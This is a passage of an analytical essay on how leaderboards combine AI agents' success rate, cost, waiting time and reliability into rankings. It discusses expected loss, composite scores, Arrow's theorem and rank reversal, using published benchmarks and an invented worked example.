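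Red Hat's *Coding Agent Leaderboard* publishes what is needed to try different prices. For each combination of model and harness, it gives the cost, time and tokens per successful task. Here are four of its results on SWE-bench Verified, with waiting added at the two wages:

| Agent | Success rate | Bill per success | Time per success | Total at $33.54 an hour | Total at $71.20 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
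| GPT-OSS-120B in Claude Code | 37.6% | $0.03 | 17 min 46 s | $9.96 | $21.11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B in OpenCode | 94.0% | $0.06 | 11 min 52 s | $6.69 | $14.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 86.8% | $0.91 | 6 min 8 s | $4.34 | $8.19 |
| GPT 5.5 (high) in Codex | 79.8% | $1.12 | 5 min 55 s | $4.43 | $8.14 |

If waiting is free, Qwen is the obvious choice among these four, since it has the highest success rate and costs only 3 cents more per success than the cheapest agent. Opus becomes cheaper per success than Qwen once waiting costs more than about $9 an hour. At the developer wage, GPT 5.5 is 5 cents cheaper than Opus, a gap far too small to matter. A faster host for Qwen could also change the order.

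Red Hat is right to publish the bill and the time separately, because readers can then put their own price on waiting. The figures per success still need the success rate beside them, because they don't include the cost of leaving tasks undone. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, has one of the two lowest bills per success on the board but fails more than 60% of the tasks.

### When nobody notices the failure

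Cost per success describes a user who keeps trying until a run succeeds. In practice a team often runs an agent once and uses the result. Zellinger and Thomson's method suits this case better. They add up the bill, the price of the wait and the price of a mistake, which for a coding agent gives

expected loss = c + v × t + (1 − p) × L

- c is the average bill for a run.
- v is the price of one minute of waiting.
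- t is the average wall-clock time of a run in minutes.
- p is the success rate, so 1 − p is the chance of failure.
- L is the average loss from a failure, beyond the bill and the wait.

The result is in dollars per task, and lower is better. A buyer can recalculate it when a price or deadline changes.

L depends heavily on how often reviewers catch failures. Suppose a failure that a reviewer catches costs $20 of a developer's time, and one that reaches users costs $500. If reviewers catch 90% of failures, L is 0.9 × $20 + 0.1 × $500 = $68. The 10% that reach users account for $50 of that. If reviewers caught only 70%, L would be $164.

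Few teams know what their undetected failures cost, but they can make a rough estimate from past incidents. Zellinger and Thomson do this for medical diagnosis. They multiply a typical malpractice payout of $500,000 by the chance that a diagnostic error leads to a lawsuit, about 1 in 1,500, and get $333 per error. This underestimates the harm because it leaves out what patients suffer when they don't sue. A software team could multiply the cost of an outage by the share of bad patches that cause one, but it would also need to account for failures that never led to an incident report.

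When the estimate of L is very uncertain, it helps to calculate the value at which the choice between two agents changes. This break-even value is the extra cost, including waiting, per additional success. On Red Hat's figures, Qwen costs 5 cents more per run than GPT-OSS-120B and succeeds 56.4 percentage points more often. If waiting is ignored, Qwen is better when a failure costs more than 9 cents. Counting waiting at $33.54 an hour raises the threshold to about $4.50, because Qwen's runs take four and a half minutes longer. Almost any failed coding task costs more than that, so this team wouldn't need a precise estimate.

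Zellinger and Thomson conclude that buyers should usually choose the most powerful model, because its price is tiny compared with the cost of mistakes. In their tests on hard mathematics questions, reasoning models were the better choice once an error cost more than 20 cents, assuming waiting was free. That advice applies less readily to coding agents, which cost far more per task than a single answer and often have similar success rates. On DeepSWE, using high effort from the start with Claude Sonnet 5 is worth the money only if a failure costs more than about $127.

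### Solved once or solved every time

The expected loss uses only the average success rate, so it ignores whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, show how much this can change a ranking. Their benchmark, Thinkingbox, has 507 business tasks, such as refunding an order or updating an insurance claim, and they ran 18 models on each task 20 times. They then divided each model's total bill in two ways, by the number of successful runs and by the number of tasks the model solved in all 20 runs:

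| Model | Success rate | Cost per success (rank) | Tasks solved all 20 times | Cost per task solved all 20 times (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | $0.127 (1st) | 82 | $9.76 (3rd) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | $0.131 (2nd) | 128 | $6.80 (1st) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | $0.291 (8th) | 231 | $7.45 (2nd) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | $0.475 (12th) | 241 | $13.30 (4th) |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in fewer runs than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it had almost three times as many tasks that it solved on every attempt. Sol is therefore cheaper for a team that can check results and retry, while Astra is cheaper for unattended work.

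The last column includes the bill for 20 runs of every task, so it is not the price of getting one task done. Dividing it by 20 gives the cost of a single pass through the benchmark per task the model solved every time, which is 34 cents for GPT-5.4, 37 cents for Astra and 49 cents for Sol. As with outcome consistency, results based on different numbers of runs are not comparable. Li and colleagues estimated the bills from token counts and the lowest suitable list prices, and left out the cost of failures.

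Leaving out waiting time, Sol has a lower expected loss than Astra whatever a failure costs, because it has a lower bill and a higher average success rate. Astra has an advantage only if the team can choose which tasks to give it. A team that had tested both agents on its own recurring jobs could give Astra the 46% it always gets right and keep the rest for people, but could give Sol only 16%.

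## Schemes that fold several axes into one score

A single buyer who can say what a minute or a failure costs can merge several axes into an expected loss in dollars. The many readers of a public leaderboard put different dollar values on each. Some designers have still merged their axes into one ranking for everybody, and seemingly technical details of the formula have often decided which entry came first.

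### Dynascore: everything in points of accuracy

*Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes a platform that Facebook's AI researchers built to rank language models on tasks such as answering questions and judging the tone of a review. The platform measured each model's accuracy, speed in examples per second and memory use. It also measured fairness (whether answers stay the same when names or pronouns change) and robustness (whether they stay the same despite typos and rewording).

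The Dynascore converts all of these into points of accuracy, using an exchange rate that comes from the models themselves. The first step is to sort the models by accuracy. For each pair of neighbors, the platform divides the difference in, say, memory by the difference in accuracy, and then it averages these ratios:

- exchange rate for M = average of |difference in M| / |difference in accuracy|
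- Dynascore = sum over all metrics of weight × M / exchange rate for M

If neighboring models differ by 2 GB of memory for each point of accuracy, saving 2 GB counts as much as gaining one point. Accuracy gets half the weight by default, and the other four metrics get an eighth each. Readers can change the weights, and the ranking updates.

On judging tone, the five modern models ranked in order of accuracy under the default weights. FastText, a small and fast older model, came last, below even a baseline that always gives the most common answer. FastText was 17 points more accurate than the baseline, but the baseline has perfect fairness and robustness because its answer never changes. When Ma and colleagues moved weight from accuracy to speed and memory, FastText rose from last place to third, displacing T5, which uses a lot of memory.

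The exchange rate is the weak part of the scheme, because two models with nearly equal accuracy can distort it. On question answering, DeBERTa scored 76.25 and ELECTRA-large 76.07, but ELECTRA used 18 GB more memory. That pair implies a rate of 102 GB per point, which raises the average over all seven pairs to about 16 GB per point. At that average rate, and with memory weighted at one eighth, the extra 18 GB lowers ELECTRA's score by only about 0.15 points. Without that pair, the rate would be 1.3 GB per point and the penalty about 1.7 points. Ma and colleagues ignore accuracy gaps below 0.0001 and concede that a higher threshold might be reasonable.

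The rate also reflects the existing models and may have little to do with what users want. Ma and colleagues call it a starting point for readers to adjust.

### CLEAR: five axes with equal weights

Mehta (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposed a score for business agents called CLEAR, after cost, latency, efficacy, assurance and reliability. Efficacy is the success rate. Assurance is the share of policy-critical actions that break no policy, and reliability is pass^8 (which Mehta calls pass@8). The formula is a weighted sum:

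CLEAR = w_C × C + w_L × L + w_E × E + w_A × A + w_R × R

The weights add up to 1, and each is 0.2 by default. Mehta rescales cost and latency so that the best agent gets 1 and the worst gets 0, but uses the other three as they are. The paper tests six agents on 300 tasks, 60 of them in software development, without publishing their composite scores. The formula gives the scores in the second-to-last column, and the last column shows what happens if all five axes are rescaled:

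| Agent | Success rate | Cost per task | Latency | Assurance | pass^8 | CLEAR | All axes rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-Tuned | 70.3% | $0.27 | 3.8 s | 0.93 | 72.8% | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| ReAct-GPT-o3 | 68.7% | $0.31 | 4.2 s | 0.85 | 52.1% | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Plan-Execute | 71.9% | $1.24 | 6.8 s | 0.88 | 64.5% | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| ToolFormer | 69.5% | $1.89 | 5.9 s | 0.82 | 55.7% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
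| ReAct-GPT4 | 72.3% | $2.87 | 8.4 s | 0.89 | 58.3% | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Reflexion | 74.1% | $5.12 | 12.7 s | 0.91 | 61.2% | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The CLEAR ranking is the same as sorting the agents by price, and the most successful agent comes last. As with the benchmarks in the Coding Agent Index, a measure affects the ranking more when agents' values are more spread out. Rescaled cost runs from 0 to 1 and can change the score by 0.2, while success runs only from 0.687 to 0.741 and can change it by about 0.01.

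Rescaling every axis to the same range drops ReAct-GPT-o3 from second to fifth. This isn't neutral either, because a gap of 5.4 points in success now counts as much as a gap of $4.85 in cost. One more solved task is implicitly worth $4.85 under the original formula and about $90 when all axes are rescaled. A buyer who saw only "equal weights" couldn't tell which of these values the score used.

Mehta's evidence for CLEAR is a survey in which 15 people who lead AI deployments rated how ready the agents were for use. The composite score correlated with their ratings at 0.83, compared with 0.41 for success alone. *AgentStripes* (2026), a later paper on grading agents, describes this result as a correlation with readiness ratings, which is more accurate than Mehta's claim that the score predicts success in production. The respondents also said they valued reliability most, whereas the equally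 weighted formula is most sensitive to cost and latency.

The paper's Pareto frontier is also wrong. It includes ReAct-GPT-o3, which Domain-Tuned beats on all five axes. It excludes Reflexion on the grounds that Plan-Execute dominates it, but Reflexion has the higher success rate and the better assurance score.

### Scaling, adding and multiplying

Designers usually choose among three ways to put an axis on a common scale:

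- **Min-max** gives (x − worst) / (best − worst), so scores run from 0 to 1.
- **A z-score** gives the distance from the average in standard deviations.
- **A logarithm** turns equal ratios into equal steps, so going from $0.10 to $0.20 counts as much as going from $1 to $2.

Here are the costs of Mehta's agents under each, with higher scores for cheaper agents. The logarithms are also rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

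| Agent | Cost per task | Min-max | z-score | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-Tuned | $0.27 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ReAct-GPT-o3 | $0.31 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Plan-Execute | $1.24 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| ToolFormer | $1.89 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| ReAct-GPT4 | $2.87 | 0.46 | −0.55 | 0.20 |
| Reflexion | $5.12 | 0.00 | −1.89 | 0.00 |

Plan-Execute costs 4.6 times as much as the cheapest agent, but min-max scaling still gives it 80% of the credit for cost because Reflexion's high price widens the range. Using the logarithm of cost reduces that to 48%. Prices on coding leaderboards often differ by a factor of ten or more, so a logarithm suits them if buyers compare costs by ratio. A buyer with a fixed budget may care more about the difference in dollars.

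Extreme values can distort z-scores. On hate-speech detection, Dynaboard's baseline, which always gives the same answer, had an average z-score of 0.24, slightly higher than the 0.23 for DeBERTa, the most accurate model. Ma and colleagues rejected z-scores because of results like this.

Min-max and z-scores also depend on which other agents are on the board. Suppose somebody adds an agent costing $50 and taking 100 seconds per task to Mehta's table. The new agent comes last under CLEAR, but it stretches both scales so far that the differences in cost and latency among the original agents nearly vanish. ReAct-GPT-o3 falls from second place to fifth, and Reflexion rises from last place to fourth. Fixing the ends of the scale in advance, at $0 and $10 for example, prevents this, but the choice of limits then determines how much extra cost a given gain in success can offset.

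Once the axes are on a scale, the designer can add or multiply them. A weighted sum lets a high score on one axis make up for a zero on another. An agent that did nothing would be free and instant and would break no policies, so it would score 0.60 under CLEAR, above both ReAct-GPT4 and Reflexion.

A weighted product raises each axis to a power and multiplies the results:

score = success rate × cost^(−w)

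With a weighted product, an agent that solves nothing scores zero. The ranking doesn't change if the designer switches from dollars to cents or adds another agent, because the formula compares ratios. The exponent w sets how large a drop in success a lower cost can offset. With w = 0.15, halving the cost makes up for a 10% relative drop in success, such as from 50% to 45%. Mehta's other measure, success divided by cost, is a weighted product with w = 1, so halving the cost makes up for solving half as many tasks. Few buyers would accept that trade for important work. A weighted product is also undefined when the cost is zero, as it may be for an agent running on a company's own machines.

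### A scaling error that decided a competition

In the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge, teams built agents for industrial maintenance, which did jobs such as finding the faults that a chiller's sensors could detect. One track tested planning and the other tested carrying out a plan. All teams used the same language model. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026), in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge*, give the scoring formula:

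- track score = 0.6 × public score + 0.3 × hidden score + 0.1 × semantic match
- final score = 0.4 × planning + 0.6 × execution

The public and hidden scores ran from 0 to 100, but the semantic match ran from 0 to 1. A component with a nominal weight of 10% therefore added at most 0.05 points to a track score. The first two teams finished 0.227 points apart:

| Rule | Winner | Margin |
|---|---|---|
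| Official formula | Smart Maintenance Crew | 0.227 |
| Semantic match rescaled to 0–100 | WaterLevel | 0.126 |
| Equal weight for both tracks | WaterLevel | 0.398 |

Patel and colleagues tried 80 combinations of track weights and scalings, and the official winner came first in 44% of them. That figure somewhat exaggerates how much the winner depends on these choices, since some combinations were extreme, such as those that ignored one track. But the contest was too close for any formula to settle, because each track had only 11 hidden tasks, and one more success on a hidden execution task would have added 1.6 points, seven times the winning margin.

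The weight on public scores also looks too high. Public scores counted twice as much as hidden scores, although the two were essentially uncorrelated in the execution track (a correlation of −0.13 across 13 teams). A team could therefore gain a lot by tuning its agent to the public tasks.

Cost was not part of the formula, but Patel and colleagues logged the tokens that each kind of work used. They warn that weighting the parts by token cost would favor questions about time-series models, the part they consider most sensitive to prompts. This is true only if cheaper parts get more weight, as these calculations show:

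| Part | Tokens per run | Variation in token use | Weight if cheap parts count more | Weight if expensive parts count more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-series models | 35,000 | 1.68 | 48% | 8% |
| Failure modes | 65,000 | 1.09 | 26% | 15% |
| Sensor data | 85,000 | 1.49 | 20% | 20% |
| Work orders | 244,000 | 0.76 | 7% | 57% |

The third column is the standard deviation of token use divided by its mean. Patel and colleagues treat a high value as a sign that participants can game the part by changing their prompts. The evidence for this is indirect, because the figure measures variation in spending, not in scores. The warning still applies to coding leaderboards that reward low cost by giving cheap tasks more weight. Such a rule changes what the benchmark tests, and the cheap tasks may be the least informative. Measuring each agent's spending on a fixed set of tasks avoids this problem.

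### USACOArena: the price list is the weighting

Instead of combining the axes after the runs, Zhou and colleagues charge agents while they work. In USACOArena, agents enter a programming contest with 12 problems worth between 1 and 10 points each, for a maximum of 54. Each agent starts with 20 million credits and has to stop when it has spent them. These are the prices:

| Action | Credits |
|---|---|
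| Generating and reading tokens | Depends on the model's price |
| Testing code | 10 |
| Buying a hint | 500 to 1,500 |
| Submitting a wrong solution | 100 |
| Each unit of elapsed time | Adjustable, 0 in the main comparison |

Penalties for wrong solutions don't count toward the limit. Agents are ranked by points, with ties broken by total credits, including penalties. An agent can therefore move up by spending nearly its whole budget on one extra point. Gemini 2.5 Pro won with an average of 14.0 points for 13.8 million credits, ahead of GPT-5-Codex with 9.4 points for 4.7 million. Ranking by points per credit would have reversed their order, since GPT-5-Codex earned about twice as many.

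When all spending comes from a single pool of credits, the prices act as weights. Tokens made up more than 99.9% of Gemini's spending, so the contest mostly limited what agents spent on tokens, despite its long price list. Gemini's wrong submissions cost about 4,100 credits, or 0.03% of its total, which is too little to discourage guessing.

Zhou and colleagues set the price of time to zero because network delays differ between providers. Any other price would have implied a strong judgement about how much speed matters. A five-hour run would use less than 1% of the budget at 10 credits per second and 90% at 1,000 credits per second.

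Zhou and colleagues also varied the prices and the credit limit on one contest. Gemini stayed first and GPT-5-Codex second in every version, which is some evidence that their order doesn't depend on the price list. GPT-5-Codex's average fell from 12.0 points in the standard contest to 4.3 with twice the credits, and Gemini's fell from 13.2 to 10.7 when tests became free. More generous terms shouldn't hurt an agent, and each variation had only three runs, so most of these changes are probably noise.

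Charging an agent during the run measures whether it can adapt to a limit, which SWE-Effi's scores don't do. But a badly chosen price affects how the agent works as well as its rank. If the price of running tests is too high, an agent that responds sensibly to the prices will submit unchecked code.

### Counting wins instead of points

A designer can avoid units by using only the order of the agents on each axis. The simplest method is to average each agent's ranks. HELM, a broad benchmark for language models, uses the mean win rate, which is the share of one-on-one comparisons a model wins across all tasks. If there are no ties, both methods give the same order.

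An extreme value can't dominate a ranking based on win rates, but the size of each win no longer matters. In Vals AI's table, Claude Opus 5 scores 0.6 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro on success but costs 13 times as much. A win rate gives each model one win.

Adding a weak agent can also change the order of the others. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, give an example with nine tasks. Three models, A, B and C, first compete alone, and then D joins them:

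| Tasks | Order before | Order after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 tasks | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 tasks | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 tasks | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

Without D, A and B tie with 10 wins each. Adding D puts B ahead by 19 wins to 16, because B beats D on all nine tasks and A beats D on only six. The order of A, B and C on each task hasn't changed. (Zhang and Hardt print 17 wins for A, but B leads either way.)

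### Arrow's theorem

Voting theory explains why such problems are hard to avoid. Each axis or task acts as a voter that ranks the agents, and the leaderboard has to turn the votes into one ranking. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least three agents and at least two voters, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of rankings by the voters.
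- **Social ordering:** the result is always a complete and consistent ranking, possibly with ties. If A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Weak Pareto:** if every voter puts A above B, so does the result.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the order of A and B in the result depends only on how each voter orders A and B.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no single voter whose strict preferences always decide the result, whatever the others prefer.

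Common leaderboard methods violate different conditions. Sorting by success alone violates non-dictatorship, because one axis determines the order. Average ranks and win rates violate independence, as adding D showed. Comparing each pair of agents by a majority of axes satisfies independence, but it can produce a cycle instead of a ranking.

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) reports such a cycle in HELM's results on formal logic questions. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and answer length (shorter was better), Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on time and length. Across groups of three accuracy and efficiency metrics, the paper found at least one cycle in 51 of 57 subjects. Ranking models by their average rank avoided the cycles, but in 44 subjects adding a model could reverse the order of two others.

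The theorem's problem may not arise in an actual table, since real axes may never produce the combinations of rankings that cause it. One pattern that avoids it is single-peaked rankings, where the agents can be placed in a line so that each axis has one top agent and the agents on each side of it rank lower the further away they are. The top three agents in Vals AI's table fit this pattern, in the order Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus ranks first on success, DeepSeek on cost and Sol on time, while DeepSeek is second on both success and time. DeepSeek therefore beats each of the others on two of the three axes, and a majority vote gives a clear ranking.

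Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics. In 1,426 of them, or 41%, the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. A leaderboard's operators can check whether their own rankings are single-peaked, but adding another agent might change that.

### When the theorem does not bind

Arrow's voters can say which agent they prefer but not by how much. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) points out that the independence condition excludes information about how strong a preference is. The economist Amartya Sen later studied rules that combine numerical utilities, and *(Im)possibility of Collective Intelligence* (2022) contrasts this approach with Arrow's.

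If all the axes have a common unit, the designer can add them. Ranking agents by expected loss in dollars gives a complete order and puts A ahead of B whenever A is better on every axis, and no single axis decides every case. Adding another agent can't change the order of A and B, because each agent's loss depends only on its own results and the buyer's prices. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule this out, because expected loss uses the size of each difference, which the theorem's independence condition forbids.

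Numerical scores need comparable scales before they can be combined meaningfully. CLEAR takes its scale from the agents on the leaderboard, and the Dynascore takes its exchange rates from them, so in either scheme a new agent can reverse the order of two existing ones. Scores in the same unit may not be comparable either. Two coding benchmarks may both report the percentage of tasks solved, but a task may take ten minutes in one and a week in the other.

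### Diversity and stability

Zhang and Hardt also measured how easily benchmarks with many tasks change their rankings. They define diversity as the amount of disagreement between tasks:

diversity = 1 − 12Σ / (n²(m³ − m))

Here n is the number of tasks and m the number of models. Each model's ranks are added up over all tasks, and Σ is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. If the ranking is the same on every task, diversity is 0. If there are only two tasks and their rankings are in opposite orders, every model has the same total, so Σ is 0 and diversity is 1.

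They measure sensitivity by how much the final ranking can move after a change that keeps the order of models on every task the same. For win rates, the change is adding weaker models. For average scores, it is replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones, which shrinks the gaps between models. If half the answers are random, a 10-point lead on that task becomes about 5 points, and the task has half as much influence on the average. Differences in spread also made cost dominate CLEAR.

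Across seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that use ranks, the more diverse benchmarks were also more sensitive. None did better than a linear trade-off between a benchmark that repeats one task, which is perfectly stable, and one with random rankings. Zhang and Hardt measured the worst change they could find, so everyday changes should usually do less damage. It is also debatable whether a task with many wrong answers should keep its old influence. But the trade-off matters for anyone merging success, cost and time. More capable agents often cost more, so rankings on these axes tend to differ, and a ranking that merges them is likely to be less stable than an average of several similar coding tests.

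### For and against a single number

People who consult a leaderboard usually want to choose one agent, and with a five-column table they have to weigh the columns themselves. Many will just sort by success, which gives every other axis a weight of zero. Publishing a formula at least lets others criticise the weights, which they can't do when each reader weighs the axes privately. Patel and colleagues could find the scaling error in the AssetOpsBench Challenge because they had the formula and the scores. Ma and colleagues argue that no ranking is right for everyone, and that a leaderboard should offer a default and let readers change it.

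The objection is that the default suits few readers but gets most of the attention. In Mehta's table, Domain-Tuned is better than ReAct-GPT-o3 and ToolFormer on every axis, so it beats them under any set of positive weights. For the other 13 of the 15 pairs, the order depends on the weights, so most of a published ranking would reflect the designer's preferences.

I think declared weights are better than hidden ones, but CLEAR declared its equal weights and they still hid a price of $4.85 per solved task.

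A designer who publishes a composite score should state each weight as a trade-off that readers can judge, such as how many dollars or minutes one more solved task is worth. It would also help to publish the range of weights over which the top agent stays first.

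## One table of results ranked by different rules

The choice of ranking rule can put any of these four invented coding agents first. Suppose each of them attempted the same 200 tasks:

| Agent | Success rate | Cost per task | Minutes per task | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | $4.00 | 20 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.74 | $1.20 | 12 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.60 | $0.30 | 5 | 0.42 |
| D | 0.72 | $1.80 | 15 | 0.64 |

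B and D have similar success rates, but B has a much lower probability of solving a task in all three runs (pass^3). This is because B solves many tasks only sometimes, while D mostly fails the same tasks every time.

### Success, cost and dominance

Sorting by success puts A first, then B, D and C. Dividing each agent's cost by its success rate gives a different order:

- A: $4.00 / 0.80 = $5.00 per success
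- B: $1.20 / 0.74 = $1.62
- C: $0.30 / 0.60 = $0.50
- D: $1.80 / 0.72 = $2.50

C has by far the lowest cost per success, although it fails 80 of the 200 tasks. Jarmak objects to ranking by score per dollar because it can favor an agent whose success rate is too low for a team to accept. A minimum success rate of 70% would exclude C and leave B with the lowest cost per success.

B dominates D on success, cost and time because it solves more tasks (74% against 72%), costs less ($1.20 against $1.80) and finishes sooner (12 minutes against 15). That leaves A, B and C on the Pareto frontier. Adding pass^3 as a fourth axis puts D back on the frontier, because D scores 0.64 and B only 0.48. The frontier then includes all four agents, so it no longer narrows the choice.

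A team that needs dependable results could instead set a minimum pass^3 and take the cheapest agent that meets it:

| Minimum pass^3 | Cheapest agent | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.42 | C | $0.30 |
| Above 0.42, up to 0.48 | B | $1.20 |
| Above 0.48, up to 0.64 | D | $1.80 |
| Above 0.64, up to 0.66 | A | $4.00 |

With a minimum of 0.60, the answer is D, the agent that B dominated on the first three axes.

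### An equal-weight score

Suppose a designer wants one score from success, cost and time, with equal weights. Min-max scaling gives the best agent on each axis 1 and the worst 0. For B, the calculation is

- success: (0.74 − 0.60) / (0.80 − 0.60) = 0.700
- cost: (4.00 − 1.20) / (4.00 − 0.30) = 0.757
- time: (20 − 12) / (20 − 5) = 0.533
- score: (0.700 + 0.757 + 0.533) / 3 = 0.663

The same steps give the other scores:

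| Agent | Success | Cost | Time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.667 |
| B | 0.700 | 0.757 | 0.533 | 0.663 |
| D | 0.600 | 0.595 | 0.333 | 0.509 |
| A | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.333 |

C leads by 0.003. If B had solved one more of the 200 tasks, it would have scored 0.672 and come first.

The success scale covers 20 percentage points and the cost scale covers $3.70, so one point of success counts as much as 18.5 cents per run. One point is one more solved task per 100 runs, so under this formula an additional solved task is worth $18.50. By the same reasoning, it is worth 75 minutes of waiting.

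C also benefits because cheap agents in this table tend to be fast, with a correlation of 0.94 between cost and time. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building indices that compare countries, warns that equal weights can count the same thing twice when two measures move together. If success had half the weight and cost and time a quarter each, B would lead with 0.673 and C would score 0.500. The handbook adds that correlated measures may still capture different things. A buyer can care about both money and time, so the correlation is a reason to reconsider the weights but not necessarily to drop either measure.

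### Adding an agent nobody should choose

Now a fifth agent, E, joins the board. It has a success rate of 0.62, costs $10.00, takes 20 minutes and has a pass^3 of 0.40. A dominates it, being equal on time and better on everything else. But E stretches the cost scale from $3.70 to $9.70, which changes B's score:

- cost: (10.00 − 1.20) / (10.00 − 0.30) = 0.9072
- score: (0.7000 + 0.9072 + 0.5333) / 3 = 0.714

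B still costs 90 cents more than C, but that gap is now 9% of the cost scale instead of 24%, so B's score rises. C already had the best possible cost score, so it stays at 0.667 and B takes the lead. The scores for success and time haven't changed. In dollar terms, adding E raises the value of one more solved task from $18.50 to $48.50, even though nobody changed the weights.

Any dominated agent that costs more than about $4.16, not just E, would put B ahead of C, as long as it doesn't stretch the other two scales. B's vendor could therefore take first place by submitting a bad agent.

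Removing dominated agents before scaling would prevent that trick, but adding an undominated agent can have the same effect. Adding one with a success rate of 0.81, a cost of $10.00 and a time of 20 minutes would put B ahead of C, with scores of 0.702 and 0.667.

Decision analysts call this rank reversal, and they have long disagreed about whether it is a fault. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) traces the debate to Belton and Gear, who found rank reversal in the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which builds scores from pairwise comparisons. Saaty and Vargas replied that a new option may legitimately change the context of a decision. Wang and Triantaphyllou treat reversals as irregularities that a reliable method should not produce. *Closing a 17-Year Gap* (2025) turns their tests into software.

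The stricter view suits a leaderboard better. E shows readers that $10 agents exist, but it doesn't change what B or C costs or how many tasks either solves, so someone who preferred C to B before has no new reason to switch.

Removing agents can also cause reversals, which matters for boards that retire old entries. *Add or multiply?* (Tofallis, 2014) gives an example with five job candidates, whose scores are scaled by dividing each value by the best one. Removing the bottom two candidates to make a shortlist completely reverses the order of the other three.

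Edalatpanah (2026), in *PEJWAK*, tested both kinds of change on eight invented suppliers, using min-max scaling and a more elaborate scoring rule. Adding a supplier that was worse than the others on all five criteria reversed the order of three pairs. Removing the original suppliers one at a time caused reversals in three of the eight cases. None involved the top supplier, so rank reversal doesn't always change the winner.

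Fixing the limits of each scale in advance prevents such reversals, as Edalatpanah proves, but the choice of limits can still change the winner. With limits of 0 to 100% for success, $0 to $10 for cost and 0 to 60 minutes for time, C beats B by 0.829 to 0.807, whether or not E is included. If the success scale starts at 50% instead, B beats C by 0.720 to 0.696.

Adding an agent can also change the ranking when agents are ranked by counting wins. Among the original four agents, B and C each win six one-on-one comparisons over the three axes. Adding E puts B ahead by nine to eight, because B beats E on every axis and C loses to E on success. C wins a majority vote against B with or without E, because C beats B on cost and time.

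### Multiplying the raw values

A weighted product of the raw values also keeps B and C in the same order when E joins. With the same exponent for cost and time, the formula is

score = success rate × cost^(−w) × minutes^(−w)

B's score divided by C's is then

(0.74 / 0.60) × (1.20 / 0.30)^(−w) × (12 / 5)^(−w) = 1.233 × 9.6^(−w)

This ratio doesn't include any value from E, but the ranking of B and C still depends on the exponent w. B is ahead at w = 0.05, where the ratio is 1.10, and C is ahead at w = 0.10, where it is 0.98. Among all the agents, A is best when w is below about 0.045, B from there to 0.093, and C above that. Tofallis explains that such weights can be read as percentages, so with an exponent of 0.05, a 1% saving in cost makes up for a relative drop in success of about 0.05%. A buyer may find that harder to judge than a price per solved task.

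The calculation has to use raw values. If the designer applies min-max scaling before multiplying, A and C both score zero because each is worst on at least one axis. D would then rank second, even though its raw results haven't changed. Edalatpanah found the same effect among the eight suppliers, five of which scored zero on a weighted product of scaled values.

### Adding pass^3 to the score

With the original four agents and pass^3 as a fourth equal-weight axis, D comes first. Its scaled pass^3 is (0.64 − 0.42) / (0.66 − 0.42) = 0.917, and B's is (0.48 − 0.42) / (0.66 − 0.42) = 0.250. A gets 1 and C gets 0. The scores are

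- A: (1.000 + 0.000 + 0.000 + 1.000) / 4 = 0.500
- B: (0.700 + 0.757 + 0.533 + 0.250) / 4 = 0.560
- C: (0.000 + 1.000 + 1.000 + 0.000) / 4 = 0.500
- D: (0.600 + 0.595 + 0.333 + 0.917) / 4 = 0.611

With this formula, a designer can make A, B, C or D win by changing the weight of pass^3 and dividing the rest equally among success, cost and time. C leads when pass^3 has less than 1.3% of the weight, B leads from 1.3% to 18.8%, D from 18.8% to 67.9%, and A above 67.9%.

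### What a failure costs

Expected loss needs no scaling. Suppose waiting costs $1 a minute and nobody checks the agent's work, so every failure goes undetected and costs L dollars. Adding the bill, the wait and the chance of failure times L gives

- A: 4.00 + 20 + 0.20 × L = 24.00 + 0.20L
- B: 1.20 + 12 + 0.26 × L = 13.20 + 0.26L
- C: 0.30 + 5 + 0.40 × L = 5.30 + 0.40L
- D: 1.80 + 15 + 0.28 × L = 16.80 + 0.28L

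B and C are equal when 13.20 + 0.26L = 5.30 + 0.40L, which gives L = 7.90 / 0.14 ≈ $56. A and B are equal at L = 10.80 / 0.06 = $180. C is therefore best when a failure costs less than about $56, B is best between about $56 and $180, and A is best above $180. D is never best because B dominates it on every quantity in the formula.

Adding E changes none of these figures, but the break-even values depend on the price of waiting. If waiting were free, they would fall to $6.43 and $46.67.

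D can win when the unit of work changes. Suppose the agent has to carry out the same job three times, and a single failure costs L however well the other runs go. The chance of avoiding that loss is pass^3, and the team pays for three runs and three waits:

- A: 72.00 + 0.34L
- B: 39.60 + 0.52L
- C: 15.90 + 0.58L
- D: 50.40 + 0.36L

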